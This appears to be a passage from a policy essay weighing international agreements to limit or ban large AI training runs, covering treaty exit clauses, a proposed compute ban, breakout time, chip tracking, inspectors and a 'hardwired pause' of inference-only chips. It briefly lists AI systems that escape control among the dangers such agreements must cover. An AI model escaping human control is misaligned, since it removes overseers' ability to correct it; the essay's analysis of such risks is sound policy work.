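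A year without a serious incident could be only weak evidence that the next generation of models is safe. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the parties think the next generation is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Existing models have an 80% chance of going a year without a serious incident if the next generation is safe, and a 70% chance if it is dangerous. Such a year then raises the probability that the next generation is safe only from 50% to 53%.

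The parties would also have to define "quiet". Finke cites a database that lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. If every such incident counted as a break in the quiet, a halt might never end, but a high threshold could hide a worsening pattern of smaller harms.

Finke examined eight arms-control and environmental agreements and found that none specified what would have to happen for the whole treaty to end because it had achieved its purpose. Their rules mostly cover states that want to leave early. For a compute limit agreed by NATO members and China, he therefore recommends the following way out:

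- The limits last for five years.
- During that time, the parties create an organisation that proposes conditions for relaxing them. These must cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society.
- If the parties cannot agree on the conditions after five years, they can extend the agreement for two more years or end it.
- A party can withdraw because of extraordinary events with four months' notice.

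The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has obtained enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of such a data centre so far took around four months. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

Giving researchers five years to work out the conditions is sensible, because nobody knows enough to write good ones today. But the limits would lapse unless the parties agreed on either the conditions or an extension, so a government that wanted to resume training could block both and wait. Keeping the limits until the parties agreed would remove the incentive to block, but it would give the most cautious government a veto over lifting them, and others might refuse to sign.

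### Banning large training runs from the start

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP without waiting for a trigger. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, because these could make smaller runs dangerous.

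This is a very low limit. Heron's cluster would reach it in less than three hours, and training DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model, took about four times as much compute as the limit allows. People could keep using existing models, and MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that developers could keep adjusting them with up to 10²³ FLOP of further training.

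MIRI would ideally limit capabilities directly, but tests may reveal that a model is dangerous too late to contain it. Developers can instead estimate how much compute a training run will use before it begins. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need, so MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the driver should brake immediately.

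MIRI admits that even its low threshold is a gamble. The compute needed for a given level of capability has fallen by about two-thirds a year. If that continued for two years before the ban took effect, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would have needed nine times as much compute at the start. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject capability tests as the main trigger because tests cannot cover unknown dangers, but they would use a broad set of tests to keep a compute threshold up to date. When a model matched earlier performance with less compute, regulators could lower the threshold.

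An early ban also makes cheating less dangerous. *AI Breakout Time* argues that each new model helps researchers build its successor faster, so going from 80% to 100% of the way to dangerous capabilities takes less time than going from 60% to 80%. If governments wait for a trigger and freeze development at a higher level, a cheater needs less time to reach those capabilities. But *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that compute continues to grow during a pause, so a secret project could reach the frozen frontier in less time as the years pass. The parties would therefore need to detect cheating faster the longer the ban lasted.

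Scher and colleagues accept that the ban would give up useful AI capabilities, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. Inspections could reveal trade or military secrets. The ban could also strengthen authoritarian government, though they think the present course carries a greater risk of this. They consider the ban worth these drawbacks because even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, and because they do not expect researchers to learn how to control superintelligence before companies build it. Someone who puts the risk far lower, or expects steady progress on safety, could reasonably prefer a trigger to the ban.

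In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are more cautious about intervention. They would set thresholds for when automated AI research becomes dangerous, and then encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest work to safety or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that slowing development would do more good than harm, but they want governments to prepare now so that slowing it is an option.

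Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their ban does not yet exist. In *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Jungpil Hahn, a professor in Singapore, calls a global pause "structurally unlikely". Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* uses the history of nuclear weapons to argue that a treaty would fail. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was ratified, and four more have acquired them since. The article argues that American military protection did more than the treaty to discourage other countries from acquiring them.

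The nuclear record is less damning than it seems, because three of those four countries, India, Pakistan and Israel, never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only North Korea joined and later left. But an AI ban could fail if even one capable country never joined. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to have enough influence to bring in or restrain nearly every other country, so their plan depends mainly on whether those two governments want it.

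The fear of losing to China may be somewhat exaggerated. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American advances. Slower American progress would therefore slow China too. But ChinaTalk considers limits on compute and delayed releases, under which American companies would keep advancing. If the United States stopped completely and alone, Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. ChinaTalk's argument therefore makes a unilateral slowdown more plausible but does little to support a unilateral ban.

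### What governments have to build first

A ban and a trigger both require governments to find the chips, check what the chips are used for and stop them if necessary. Each of these tasks would take months or years to arrange after an emergency.

New chips are the easiest to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only one, the Dutch company ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Inspectors could follow production at these few sites, and governments could shut down any factory they could not track. Chips already sold are much harder to find, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), so governments that wait for an incident before starting a register will have more untracked chips to look for.

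Once inspectors have found the chips, they also have to tell training from permitted use. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* sets out some demanding technical options, such as having developers prove what more than 95% of their chips' computation was for, or wipe the chips' memory every few minutes. Its author knew of no prototype good enough to give confidence that such checks would slow training substantially. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that even a perfect check could not detect research or training in a secret data centre.

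Human inspectors could fill some of these gaps. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a proposal to place American and Chinese inspectors inside frontier AI companies. They could walk around the premises and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but not change anything. The same inspectors could check both test results and incident reports, so an agreement with two triggers might not need two inspection systems. The main difficulty would be persuading companies and their governments to give a rival this much access.

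The "hardwired pause", a proposal published by William Fithian, Wesley Holliday and their co-authors in early October 2026, would put much of the enforcement into the chips themselves. Factories would switch to making inference-only chips. Three of the proposal's writers explain in Mint that governments would then phase out the older training chips. Some of the new chips could have an approved model built permanently into their circuits. Researchers could still use training chips for declared work at internationally supervised sites.

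Fithian told Nautilus that OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train Astra. Such a project would be hard to disguise as ordinary business, and buying so many chips would leave sales and tax records. The researchers think that a pause could last ten years or more if the United States and China both wanted it and could check on each other. They acknowledge that the two governments might lose patience, that an incomplete count of existing chips could undermine the agreement, and that existing AI companies could become privileged monopolists.

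A hardwired pause would be too slow for the first days after an incident, since factories need time to switch to new chips. Governments would first have to stop training on existing chips, using inspectors and whatever technical checks were ready. Phasing out training chips would also make a false alarm very expensive to reverse. Requiring both a failed test and an incident might therefore be a reasonable rule for deciding when to begin replacing the chips, though it is a poor rule for starting a halt.
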